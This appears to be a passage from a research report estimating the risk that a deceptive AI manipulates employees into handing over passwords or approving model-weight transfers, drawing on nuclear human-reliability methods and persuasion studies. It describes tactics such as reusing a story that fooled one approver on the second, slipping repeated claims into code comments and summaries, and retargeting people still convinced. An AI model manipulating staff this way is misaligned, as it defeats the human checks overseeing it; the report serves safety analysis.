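| 5,000 on each of 10 employees | over 99.9% | 98.0% | 46.3% |

If only employees differ, the formula becomes more accurate as the AI spreads its attempts over more people, and it is exact when nobody faces more than one. If the uncertainty is about the model, the number of people makes no difference. Making ten times as many attempts then raises the risk only from 32.5% to 46.3%, because most of the remaining probability comes from the case where the model is hardly persuasive.

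The lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the expected number of successes in the last row is 50 in every column, provided the AI carries on after it succeeds. When the uncertainty is about the model, the 46.3% of cases with at least one success have about 108 on average. The developer has either a model that rarely persuades anybody or one that has persuaded many of the staff. Hiring more careful employees might lower everyone's p, but the developer needs evidence about the model to find out which of the two it has.

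### When the AI has to deceive two people

Shared causes usually make successes positively associated, which lowers the chance of at least one success. But some safeguards fail only if several people give in. A company may require two employees to approve any transfer of model weights, for example, so that the AI has to deceive both. Dependence then works against the company. If each approver gives in with probability p, and c is the covariance between the two outcomes, then

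chance of deceiving at least one = 2p − p² − c

chance of deceiving both = p² + c

Dependence between two approvers lowers the probability that at least one is manipulated by the same amount that it raises the probability that both are. If each has a 0.001 probability of being manipulated, independence gives 0.1999% for at least one and one in a million for both. A covariance of 0.00005, which is a correlation of only 0.05, lowers the first figure to 0.195% and makes the second 51 times as large.

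Engineers who assess nuclear power plants face a similar problem when one operator is supposed to catch another's mistake. Many use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), set out in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation for the chance of a second error after a first. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one, which for the two approvers reads

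chance that the second gives in, if the first did = w + (1 − w) × p

The weight w is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. When both people have the same p, w is also the correlation between the two outcomes. Multiplying the result by p gives the chance that both give in.

| Dependence (illustration, p = 0.001) | Second gives in, if first did | Both give in, per attempt | At least once in 5,000 attempts |
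|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1% | 1 in a million | 0.5% |
| Low | 5.1% | 51 in a million | 22.5% |
| Moderate | 14.4% | 144 in a million | 51.3% |
| High | 50% | 500 in a million | 91.8% |
| Complete | 100% | 1,000 in a million | 99.3% |

The last column treats the 5,000 attempts on the pair as independent of one another. Even under that assumption, raising the dependence between the approvers from zero to low increases the yearly risk from 0.5% to 22.5%.

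Zero dependence between two people's checks is hard to justify. In the NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook, Swain and Guttmann call it "most unusual" for one person's check to be independent of another's work, and they expect dependence to grow with similarity in status, training and responsibility. Two engineers from the same team would be similar in all three. The draft also gives the example of a firm that prepares tax returns. The firm can catch a client's arithmetic mistakes, but if the client hands over false yet believable records, its work depends completely on them. Two approvers who both rely on an AI's description of a transfer depend on the AI in much the same way.

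The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis* (2005) advises analysts not to give credit for two checks that use the same aids and cues. It also suggests that, without a specific justification, the combined probability of all the human failures in an accident sequence shouldn't be set below about 1 in 100,000. At that level, it is hard to rule out an unmodelled common cause. The one-in-a-million figure for two independent approvers is ten times lower.

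### Expert judgement from nuclear plants

THERP's weights are expert judgements about operators who make honest mistakes, and nobody derived them from people whom an AI is trying to deceive. This is a valid objection to the numerical values. Yang and Park point out that the weights never had a documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades even though the handbook recommended revising them. The 1980 draft tells analysts to use real data instead wherever they exist.

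The NRC's later guidance also leaves the numbers uncertain. For errors made before an accident, it gives a 1–10% chance of a second error at low dependence. For errors made during an accident, it suggests multiplying the independent probability by 3 to 10 at low to moderate dependence. At p = 0.001, the chance of deceiving both approvers is 10 to 100 in a million under the first rule and 3 to 10 in a million under the second.

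Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights from data. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor and estimated dependence of 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. These estimates are very uncertain and probably too high. Each is based on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the published list includes only pairs with at least one joint failure. The calculation also assumes that, without dependence, students would fail the second action only 0.1% of the time, although they failed the first in 6–33% of trials. If the second action was simply difficult for students, the method counts that difficulty as dependence.

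The San Diego emails offer a rough check from outside the nuclear industry. If two employees receive the same message, chosen at random from the ten, the probability that both click is 2.5%, compared with 1.6% if their clicks were independent. In THERP's terms, w is 8%, between low and moderate dependence. It isn't clear how to apply this result to a success rate of 0.1%. If w stayed at 8%, the chance of deceiving both approvers would be about 80 times the independent figure. If all the click rates shrank in proportion, it would be 1.6 times the independent figure.

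An AI that is trying to deceive people could produce more dependence than either calculation suggests. Once the first approver has agreed, the AI can reuse the story that worked and tell the second that a colleague has already signed off. A company can reduce the dependence by giving the second approver information that doesn't come from the AI, or a different procedure for checking it. THERP covers only positive dependence, so it has no level for a second approver who becomes more suspicious because the first one agreed too easily.

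The case against assuming independence holds even if the weight is much smaller than THERP's. If p = 0.001, a weight of 0.001 doubles the chance of deceiving both approvers, from one in a million to two in a million. To show with 99% confidence that the chance is no higher than that, a developer would need to run about 2.3 million independent tests on pairs of approvers without a single success.

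## How long the effect of one AI conversation lasts

Lasting differences between people make the hazard fall over a series of attempts. An AI could reverse that trend if each failed attempt left the employee a little easier to persuade. For this to happen, some of the effect of one conversation must still be there when the next one starts. Retention is the share of an immediate persuasive effect that is still measurable after a given time:

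retention after time t = effect after time t / immediate effect

Both effects are differences from a control group, so changes that would have happened anyway cancel out. If retention is zero by the next conversation, the earlier conversation can't add to the next one's effect. Persuasion alone then gives no reason to expect a rising hazard, though permissions the employee has already granted could still raise it. Retention makes no difference to what happens during a conversation. An employee who pastes a password into the chat has disclosed it, even if they regret it an hour later.

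How long an effect must last to influence the next attempt depends on how often the AI tries. With 20 attempts in an eight-hour day, as in the earlier illustration, the next attempt comes 24 minutes later, when an effect that halved every hour would still have 76% of its original strength. If the AI tried in only one conversation out of a hundred, it would make about one attempt a week, so the effect would have to last about a week. Researchers have measured how much of an effect remains after two weeks to ten months, but mostly for opinions, which people don't always act on.

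### From 13 points to 2 in ten months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is a major source of the idea that AI persuasion lasts. It reported that a short conversation with a chatbot weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that this effect faded little over two months. Later studies of political opinions found that the effects faded far more.

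*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far. UK adults rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader (such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser), and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political instead. Of the 4,055 participants, 2,782 rated the same proposals again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation (median ten).

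The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (pp), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI therefore kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, but this doesn't prove that AI persuasion is more durable. If the immediate effects are treated as exact, the 95% confidence intervals for the share retained are 3–26% for the AI and 0–26% for the humans. The AI's effect was clearly larger at first, and it was still 1.5 pp larger at the end.

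Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though they had a reason to expect it to. Opinions that people change without much scrutiny tend to be less stable, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people little time to think of counterarguments.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1 and decided again, and neither effect was detectable. But the follow-up was too imprecise to show that effects on donations fade faster than effects on opinions. If donations had kept 14% of the effect, the AI's lead over the canvassers would have shrunk from 14.7 to about 2 pence, which is well within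 the follow-up's 95% confidence interval of −2.2 to 5.0 pence.

### What is left after a month

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, similar experiment with a shorter follow-up. UK participants discussed a political issue with one of several models for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 2.94 pp, or 41%, more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, which puts the immediate effect of a conversation at about 10 pp. A month later, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the part of the experiment that covered ten issues, and 42% in a part that covered many more.

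Americans retained somewhat more of the effect in an experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Of 5,198 participants, 3,412 answered again five weeks later. On a five-point index of three questions, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points, so 57% of it remained. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had almost the same effect at both times (0.349 and 0.196 points), so the chatbot's effect was about as lasting as the video's.

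The share of the effect that lasts depends on how it is measured. When Chen and colleagues counted only whether people supported the tuition policy, the chatbot's effect fell over time from 15.5 to 6.9 percentage points, so 45% of it remained. On the question of whether the government should help immigrants pay for college, 37% remained.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. They surveyed participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. Their estimates imply that the conversation initially shifted these respondents' candidate preference by about 2.4 points out of 100. They report that slightly more than a third of this shift persisted, based on a regression that predicts each person's opinion change at the follow-up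 from their change right after the conversation.

A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups gives a retention of 26%, which isn't significantly different from zero. Retention also varies widely between the candidates. The gap between the groups in the share who would vote for Harris hardly changed (3.1 pp at first, 3.0 pp later), while the gap for Trump almost disappeared (2.2 pp at first, 0.04 pp later).

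The regression is more precise, but it doesn't isolate the AI's effect. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), who used the same method in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, cautioned that it captures lasting belief change from any source. It can even show persistence when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose the conversation has no effect, and people's answers vary randomly around a fixed opinion, so that any two answers by the same people correlate at, say, 0.9. Among people who gave the same first answer, those with a higher second answer probably held a more favourable opinion all along, so they will also tend to answer higher a month later. The regression would then give a retention of 47%. Lin and colleagues checked their method with simulations, but these don't include this kind of random variation in the first two answers. The 26%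 estimate is therefore safer, although very uncertain.

### Two weeks without visible decay

Two small studies from 2026 found no decay in the effect after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above the midpoint and for a stricter one if it was below. Forty-seven of the participants returned after 14–16 days.

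In Teng and colleagues' study, a chatbot that argued for leniency lowered the average rating by 0.47 points relative to control scenarios, which participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot. The difference was the same at the follow-up, so retention was about 100%. Teng and colleagues write that the effect persisted and even grew stronger. The average rating did fall from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81 at the follow-up, but control ratings also fell by 0.17 between the last two measurements. An overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared after two weeks.

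The design also makes it hard to tell persuasion from chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. The control scenarios can't rule out this explanation, because their average rating was already close to the middle, but Teng and colleagues report a separate analysis that does.

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, had 400 people talk with an AI either about intellectual humility (recognizing that one's own beliefs may be wrong) or about an unrelated topic. The conversation on humility raised scores on a seven-point questionnaire by 0.187 points relative to the control group, both immediately and 14 days later. The AI guided people through exercises and didn't argue for any particular claim, so this is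 only loosely comparable to manipulation. The result doesn't contradict the studies that found decay, because the confidence interval for the change between the two measurements includes a loss of about half the effect. If an effect shrinks by the same proportion each day and falls to 39% in a month, about 64% is left after 14 days, and the study couldn't have distinguished that from no decay.

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) measured how 576 Americans chose on a screen between sustainable and conventional versions of four products, before and after a session with one of four talking avatars, a text chatbot or nobody. Each avatar raised the number of sustainable choices by 0.40 to 0.61 compared with the control group. About two months later, 287 of the participants returned, and only one avatar, a beluga whale, still had a significant effect (0.66 choices). No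 avatar had a significant effect on environmental attitudes after correction for multiple comparisons.

The beluga's effect was larger after two months than at the start, but participants could have another session with the same avatar in between, so the result doesn't measure how long the effect of a single conversation lasts. The text chatbot, which most resembles a workplace assistant, had no initial effect on the choices, so there was nothing to track over time.

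| Study and measure | Participants (share who returned) | Immediate effect | Delay | Remaining effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026): policy opinions | 4,055 (69%) | 12.9 pp | 10 months (median) | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | as above | 7.3 pp | 10 months (median) | 0.4 pp, not significant | 5% |
| The same, donations after talking to the AI | 2,888 | 21.3 pence of £1 | 4.5 months | not detectable | unclear |
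| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025): political opinions | 29,560 (all models) | about 10 pp | 1 month | about 4 pp | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues: immigration policy | 5,198 (66%) | 0.363 of 5 points | 5 weeks | 0.206 points | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues: candidate preference | about 2,300 (84%) | about 2.4 of 100 points | over a month | not significant | 26% (groups) or 34% (regression) |
| Teng and colleagues: moral leniency | 53 (89%) | 0.47 of 9 points | 2 weeks | 0.47 points | about 100% |
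| Mahjabin and Baten: intellectual humility | 400 (87%) | 0.187 of 7 points | 2 weeks | 0.187 points | about 100% |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn: product choice, beluga avatar | 576 (50%) | 0.49 of 4 choices | 2 months | 0.66 choices | unclear, sessions repeated |

### Why no single half-life fits

A developer who wants to know what is left after a day or a week has to work it out from these figures. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same proportion in every equal period. Its half-life, the time it takes to fall by half, then follows from a single measurement of retention R after time t:

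half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(1/R)

The three studies that measured a clear decay imply different half-lives. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month, which implies a half-life of about 22 days. Chen and colleagues found that 57% remained, which implies about six weeks. In the third study, the effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points in ten months, which implies about 3.6 months.

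Some of this disagreement may be sampling error. The confidence interval for the ten-month effect implies a half-life of two to five months, and the one for the five-week effect implies roughly four to twelve weeks, so the ranges overlap. The studies also differ in their models, topics and questions. If Chen and colleagues had used only the yes-or-no question about tuition, they would have estimated a half-life of 30 days instead of six weeks.

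Another explanation is that decay slows over time. The two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues can be roughly compared because both measured how far UK adults from the same recruitment platform moved on political issues. If their results lie on one curve, about 39% of the effect remains after one month and 15% after ten months. The half-life would be 22 days during the first month and more than six months during the next nine.

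Decay of this kind is easy to explain. Part of the effect may come from arguments that are fresh in people's minds and soon forgotten, and part from facts they remember or a view they have adopted. It could also come from differences between people. If some lose the effect quickly and others slowly, the average decay slows because after a while only the slow ones have any effect left to lose. Suppose three quarters of the effect has a half-life of two weeks and the remaining quarter has a half-life of one year. This illustrative mixture fits both studies, which no single half-life does:

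| Assumed decay (illustration) | Left after 1 day | After 1 month | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 22 days | 97% | 39% | 0.007% |
| Half-life of 6 weeks | 98% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Half-life of 3.6 months | 99% | 83% | 15% |
| Mixture of 2 weeks and 1 year | 96% | 41% | 14% |
| Measured by Hackenburg and colleagues | not measured | 36–42% | 14% |

Many other curves would fit two points equally well, so the mixture is no basis for a forecast either. But it shows the danger of extrapolating from one half-life. A developer who used a half-life of 22 days would predict that a 12.9-point effect shrinks to 0.001 percentage points after ten months, but the measured value is 1.9 points. If they used 3.6 months, they would predict that twice as much of the effect remains after one month as the 2025 study found.

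The first column matters most for employees who use an AI every day, but no data support it, because none of these studies surveyed people again within the first two weeks. Under all four assumptions, nearly all of the effect remains after a day, but only because each one spreads the loss over weeks. An effect that dropped to 40% overnight and stayed there for a month would match the 2025 result just as well. The next morning's conversation would start with 40% of the previous day's effect instead of 97%, which makes a large difference to any model of how effects build up across conversations.

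### Missing participants and polite answers

About a third of the participants in the two largest follow-ups with known return rates didn't come back. Lin and colleagues tested the assumption that all missing participants had returned to their old opinion, and their regression estimate fell from 34% to 25%. The same assumption would lower the share of the effect that remained in Chen and colleagues' study from 57% to 37%, and the ten-month figure from about 15% to 10%.

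This assumption is cautious for researchers who want to show that persuasion lasts, but a developer who wants to show that a deployment is safe should assume the opposite, that the missing people kept the whole effect. Retention would then be 72% after five weeks and 41% after ten months. Neither extreme is likely, but because of the missing data, the ten-month figure could be anywhere between 10% and 41%, before accounting for sampling error.

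Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and that the AI's lead remained after adjusting for differences in who dropped out. This supports the comparison between AI and human persuaders more than it supports the 14%. The team hadn't preregistered the follow-up. Participants had about four conversations each, usually on different issues, but a few discussed the same issue in more than one study, so the effect doesn't always come from a single conversation.

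Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want, out of politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain an effect that is still there months later. That is a good argument that some of the persuasion was real, but the retention figure could still be wrong. Politeness is probably strongest right after the conversation, when it is obvious what the AI was arguing for. To illustrate, if politeness accounted for 4 of the initial 12.9 points, the real effect was 8.9 points at first, and the 1.9 points that remained were 21% of it. Polite answers in the first survey therefore make persuasion look stronger but less durable than it is.

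### From paid participants to trained staff

Most of these experiments dealt with questions on which many people have no firm opinion. For the ten issues in their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose proposals with moderate public support, so that opinions could move in either direction. An engineer's view that nobody should share access tokens is probably firmer, because training, written rules and colleagues reinforce it. A conversation might move it less, and reminders at work might undo the effect sooner.

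Other beliefs at work have no such protection. An employee may never have thought about a technical detail such as whether a particular service needs write access to a storage system. Nobody else is likely to bring it up, so a false belief about it may go unchallenged until something goes wrong. Someone whom an AI has persuaded about a political issue, by contrast, keeps hearing the other side in the news. Retention could therefore be higher for these workplace beliefs than for political opinions, but no study here has measured it.

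Paid participants are also more attentive than most people would be. Chen and colleagues recruited some people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, offering a dollar to talk with their chatbot, and in 59% of these conversations the person typed nothing. Employees are closer to the paid participants in how attentive they are, since they need the AI's answers to do their jobs. But their conversations are about work, so an AI would have to fit its persuasion into them. A remark in the middle of a debugging session may have a smaller effect than 14 minutes of argument about a single question, and the effect may fade at a different rate.

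An AI that fails with one request may also come back with a different one. The first conversation's effect on related questions may then matter more than how much of the original change in opinion is left. Costello and colleagues looked for such an effect after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. An AI conversation held shortly after the attempt lowered belief in conspiracy theories about it by about 7 points out of 100. After a second attempt two months later, the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about the new attempt were about half as high among those who had had the conversation.

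A similar experiment followed the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. About a month later, the AI conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a new attack on a church, although it had lowered general conspiracy beliefs by 3.3 points. Carry-over is therefore possible but far from reliable.

All the retention figures are averages, but a safety case also depends on how the effect is spread across people. A retention of 14% could mean that everyone keeps about a seventh of the effect, or that one person in seven keeps all of it and the rest keep nothing. In the second case, an AI that can tell who is still convinced has a much better target for its next attempt.

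### Correcting what the AI said

Instead of waiting for an effect to fade, a company can tell employees that the AI has misled them and give them the correct information. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this kind of correction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed argued that it was true. Their belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told them about the deception, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

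The result was similar with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 15.4 after the correction, and ended 3.2 points below the starting level. False beliefs induced by an AI are therefore not especially hard to correct, at least when the correction comes immediately.

The experiment can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction, because everyone in that group received one. The researchers also didn't measure whether the correction lasted. The reported drop may overstate the change in belief, because people who have just learned that an AI lied to them may be embarrassed to say they still believe the lie.

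The researchers knew whom the AI had deceived and had a record of every false claim, but a company may have neither advantage. It would first have to notice the manipulation, by monitoring conversations or through an employee's report. If the AI makes several attempts a day, it could make dozens more before the correction arrives, each on an employee who still believes what it told them earlier. A correction also can't recover a password or a copy of the model weights that an employee has already handed over. A developer that relies on corrections in a safety case therefore needs evidence of how quickly the company would detect a failed attempt.

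## Whether repeated conversations add up

The effect of a conversation can last without accumulating when the conversation is repeated. Suppose an AI argues that a backup service needs wider permissions, and this moves an employee's view by 13 points on a 0–100 scale. A week later, about 10 of those points are left, and the AI argues the same case again. If the second conversation adds another 13 points, the employee is now 23 points from where they started, and the effect has accumulated. But the second conversation may only remind the employee of an argument they had half-forgotten, which would take them back to 13 points.

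The follow-up studies don't show which of these cases holds, because they measured how much of an effect remained, not how another conversation would have changed it. The difference matters a lot for a safety case. If each conversation only renews the effect of the last, the employee is about as easy to manipulate in the hundredth conversation as in the first, and a success rate from first conversations remains usable. If the effects add up, the hazard rises with each conversation.

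### Where a build-up levels off

Let x be the total effect right after a conversation, r the share of it that is left when the next one starts, and g the gain from each conversation. The simplest model of accumulation is then

x_next = r·x + g

The effect is g after the first conversation, g(1 + r) after the second and g(1 + r + r²) after the third. After n conversations it is

x_n = g × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

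Because r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero and the effect levels off at g/(1 − r). At that level, each new conversation adds exactly as much as the employee has forgotten since the last one.

The one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues implied a half-life of 22 days. With one conversation a week, r is 0.80 and the effect levels off at about 5g. Their later ten-month follow-up gave a half-life of 3.6 months, which raises r to 0.957 and the plateau to about 23g.

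The height of the plateau is 1.44 times the number of conversations in one half-life, plus a half. The time to reach it depends only on the half-life, not on whether the AI tries weekly or daily. The effect reaches half its final level after one half-life and 90% after 3.3 half-lives, which is about ten weeks for the shorter half-life and a year for the longer one.

If decay slows over time, a short experiment can miss most of the build-up. Both follow-ups fit an illustrative mixture in which three quarters of the effect has a half-life of two weeks and one quarter has a half-life of a year. After eight weekly conversations, this mixture gives about 4g, about the same as a single half-life of 22 days. After a year of weekly conversations, it gives 12g, compared with 5g for the single half-life, and it eventually levels off at about 21g. Most of that 21g comes from the slow quarter, whose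 slower decay hardly shows in the first two months.

### Why the gains must shrink

At 13 points per conversation, roughly what the AI achieved in the 2026 debating experiments, the two plateaus are 66 and 300 points. The scale has only 100, and someone who starts in the middle can move at most 50 in either direction. The gains therefore have to get smaller as the effect grows. One way to model this is to let each conversation close a fixed share k of the distance that remains to some maximum M:

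x_next = r·x + k × (M − r·x)

This levels off at kM/(1 − r(1 − k)). With M = 50 and k = 0.26, the first conversation again gains 13 points.

| Weekly conversations (illustration) | Constant gain, 22-day half-life | Constant gain, 3.6 months | Shrinking gain, 22-day half-life | Shrinking gain, 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 38 | 49 | 28 | 33 |
| 8 | 54 | 90 | 31 | 42 |
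| 26 | 65 | 205 | 32 | 45 |
| Plateau | 66 | 300 | 32 | 45 |

Gains could also shrink if the AI uses its best arguments first and has only weaker ones left for later, or if the employee gets irritated at hearing the same case for the fifth time. If the irritation is strong enough, g turns negative and resistance accumulates instead.

Even with shrinking gains, accumulated persuasion can greatly increase the total risk. Suppose the employee's chance of giving in is 0.1% in the first conversation and doubles for every ten points of earlier persuasion that remain when a conversation starts. This link between attitude and action is invented for illustration. Over 52 weekly attempts, the compounding formula gives a total risk of 5.1%, while the exact formula gives about 25% with the shorter half-life and 59% with the longer one.

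In both cases the hazard levels off along with the attitude, at about 0.6% and 1.9%. A developer who knew these levels would get estimates of 27% and 63% from the compounding formula, which are slightly too high and therefore safe to use. So accumulation doesn't rule out a simple formula, as long as the developer measures the success rate on people who have already had many conversations with the AI.

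### Eight weeks of covert argument

The most direct test of repeated AI persuasion so far is a preregistered field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot without this modification. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

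Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal in size, the standard error of the comparison would be about 0.04 standard deviations before adjusting for people's initial opinions, so the covert effect may well be zero. Even the top of the resulting 95% range, about 0.12, is a third of the open conversation's effect.

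A lack of accumulation across conversations can't by itself explain this result. With a half-life of 22 days, a single conversation as strong as the open one would still leave an effect of 0.06 standard deviations after eight weeks, even if it took place on the first day. That is almost twice the measured effect, so either the covert arguments were much weaker than the open ones, or many participants never encountered them.

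The result would look the same if the topic had come up too rarely. Suppose one participant in five had a single conversation about the policy, at a random time during the eight weeks, and it was as persuasive as the open one. With the same half-life, the average effect at the end would be 0.034 standard deviations, which is the measured value, but it could not show whether effects accumulate because nobody had a second conversation. If everybody had instead discussed the policy once a week, effects of full strength that added up without shrinking would have reached about 1.5 standard deviations, and the data would rule that out.

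Data on ordinary chatbot use suggest that exposure was rare. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults shared over a year, or about one per person per week. About 7.8% of the conversations involved politics, government or law. Of those, 43% were about society at large, and most of the rest were about the person's own taxes, benefits or legal situation. At that rate, the average person would have about 0.27 conversations on public affairs in eight weeks, across all issues. More than half of the people had no political conversation all year.

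People in an experiment may use their chatbot more than this. If they used it ten times as much, and one in ten of their conversations on public affairs dealt with the chosen policy, each would have had 0.27 relevant conversations on average, close to the 0.2 that would explain the whole result. The estimate is crude, partly because a question about one's own taxes could also lead to discussion of an economic policy. But it shows that rare exposure is enough to explain the result without assuming that persuasion fails to accumulate.

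Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment supports this well, and the reason the covert effect was small doesn't matter for this conclusion. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) is also consistent with it. Only 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections, and 40% of those, or about 3% of adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

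The experiment also favours the developer in one respect. A misaligned AI manipulating an employee would have to hide what it was doing, as the covert chatbot did, so the 21 points from an open conversation are probably a poor guide to what it could achieve in one attempt. But a safety case needs evidence about people who meet the same argument repeatedly. Most participants didn't, so the average across them can't provide it.

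### Four weeks on one topic

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with an AI in spring 2025. The researchers assigned each person one of four models and one of three topics (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation). Both stayed the same throughout, so participants couldn't avoid the topic. Each conversation had ten turns. Before each one, participants filled in questionnaires on their personality and their trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and how human the AI had seemed. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a charity connected with the topic.

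Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed these conversations in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* and found inertia in people's convictions over the four weeks. Taken at face value, this is evidence against accumulation. If every weekly session had caused a further large drop in people's confidence in their arguments, conviction should have kept falling.

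However, a hidden instruction in the first turn told the models to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, rather than to persuade the participant of a particular view. Later hidden instructions told them to keep their answers to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. On-screen prompts encouraged participants to demand details, argue back and question the AI's certainty. Someone who spends four weeks defending a position against criticism may well become more attached to it, but an employee whom an AI is quietly leading towards a bad decision doesn't get this practice in defending a position.

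The project also had no group that answered the questionnaires without talking to an AI. A stable average could therefore mean that the conversations had no lasting effect, or that they weakened convictions that would otherwise have strengthened as people wrote about the topic each week. Researchers cannot add up the four answers about opinion change, because participants reported how much their opinion changed but not in which direction. A participant who reports a change of 30 points in each of two consecutive weeks may have moved 60 points or returned to where they began.

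The results include only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered. Of those, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 passed the quality checks. People who found the AI annoying or unconvincing may have left, which would make those who stayed easier to persuade than average. But people who didn't care much about the topic may also have left, and their opinions might have been the easiest to change.

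Carrillo and colleagues report that participants who were more susceptible to AI-driven opinion change tended to be more agreeable and extraverted, to trust language models more and to enjoy thinking more. The last trait suggests that thoughtful employees are not necessarily safe. Because susceptibility varies, a flat average can also hide accumulation in a minority. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of people gained ten points a week for four weeks and nobody else moved, the average would rise by only two points in total.

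### Agreeing more often

Another month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), did find a change over time. It tracked how people talked with an AI that helped them judge misinformation. On its measure of agreement in conversation, participants agreed with the AI 20.9% of the time in the first week and 28.5% four weeks later. The evidence is strongest for a rise in the first two weeks, since the further change between weeks 2 and 4 wasn't statistically significant. These results are consistent with an effect that builds up and then levels off, but also with many other patterns.

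This measure is arguably closer to a hazard than an attitude score is, because it captures how readily people go along with the AI in later conversations. But the increase may not come from accumulated persuasion, because the AI's behaviour also changed over time. It agreed with participants more (6.6%, up from 3.9%), and the share of its contributions that the study classed as independent thinking rose from 16.9% to 24.8%. People may have agreed with it more because its answers were better. The AI was also helping them reject false claims, so agreeing with it was often right.

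Practice with an AI doesn't seem to automatically teach regular users to think for themselves about what it tells them, or to resist manipulation. The participants' independent thinking stayed at 6–7% throughout, with no significant change, and the AI's help didn't improve their own judgement.

An older reason to expect repetition to matter is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have come across it before. Advertisers also rely on repetition, until it starts to bore or annoy the audience. An AI at work could repeat a claim without seeming to argue for it, by putting it in a code comment one day and in a meeting summary the next. It could also vary the wording, which might delay the annoyance.

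Hearing many times that a service "normally" has write access could make an employee believe it. But whether they then grant the access also depends on the rules they work under, how much is at stake and who else will see the change.

### Persuading people who aren't listening

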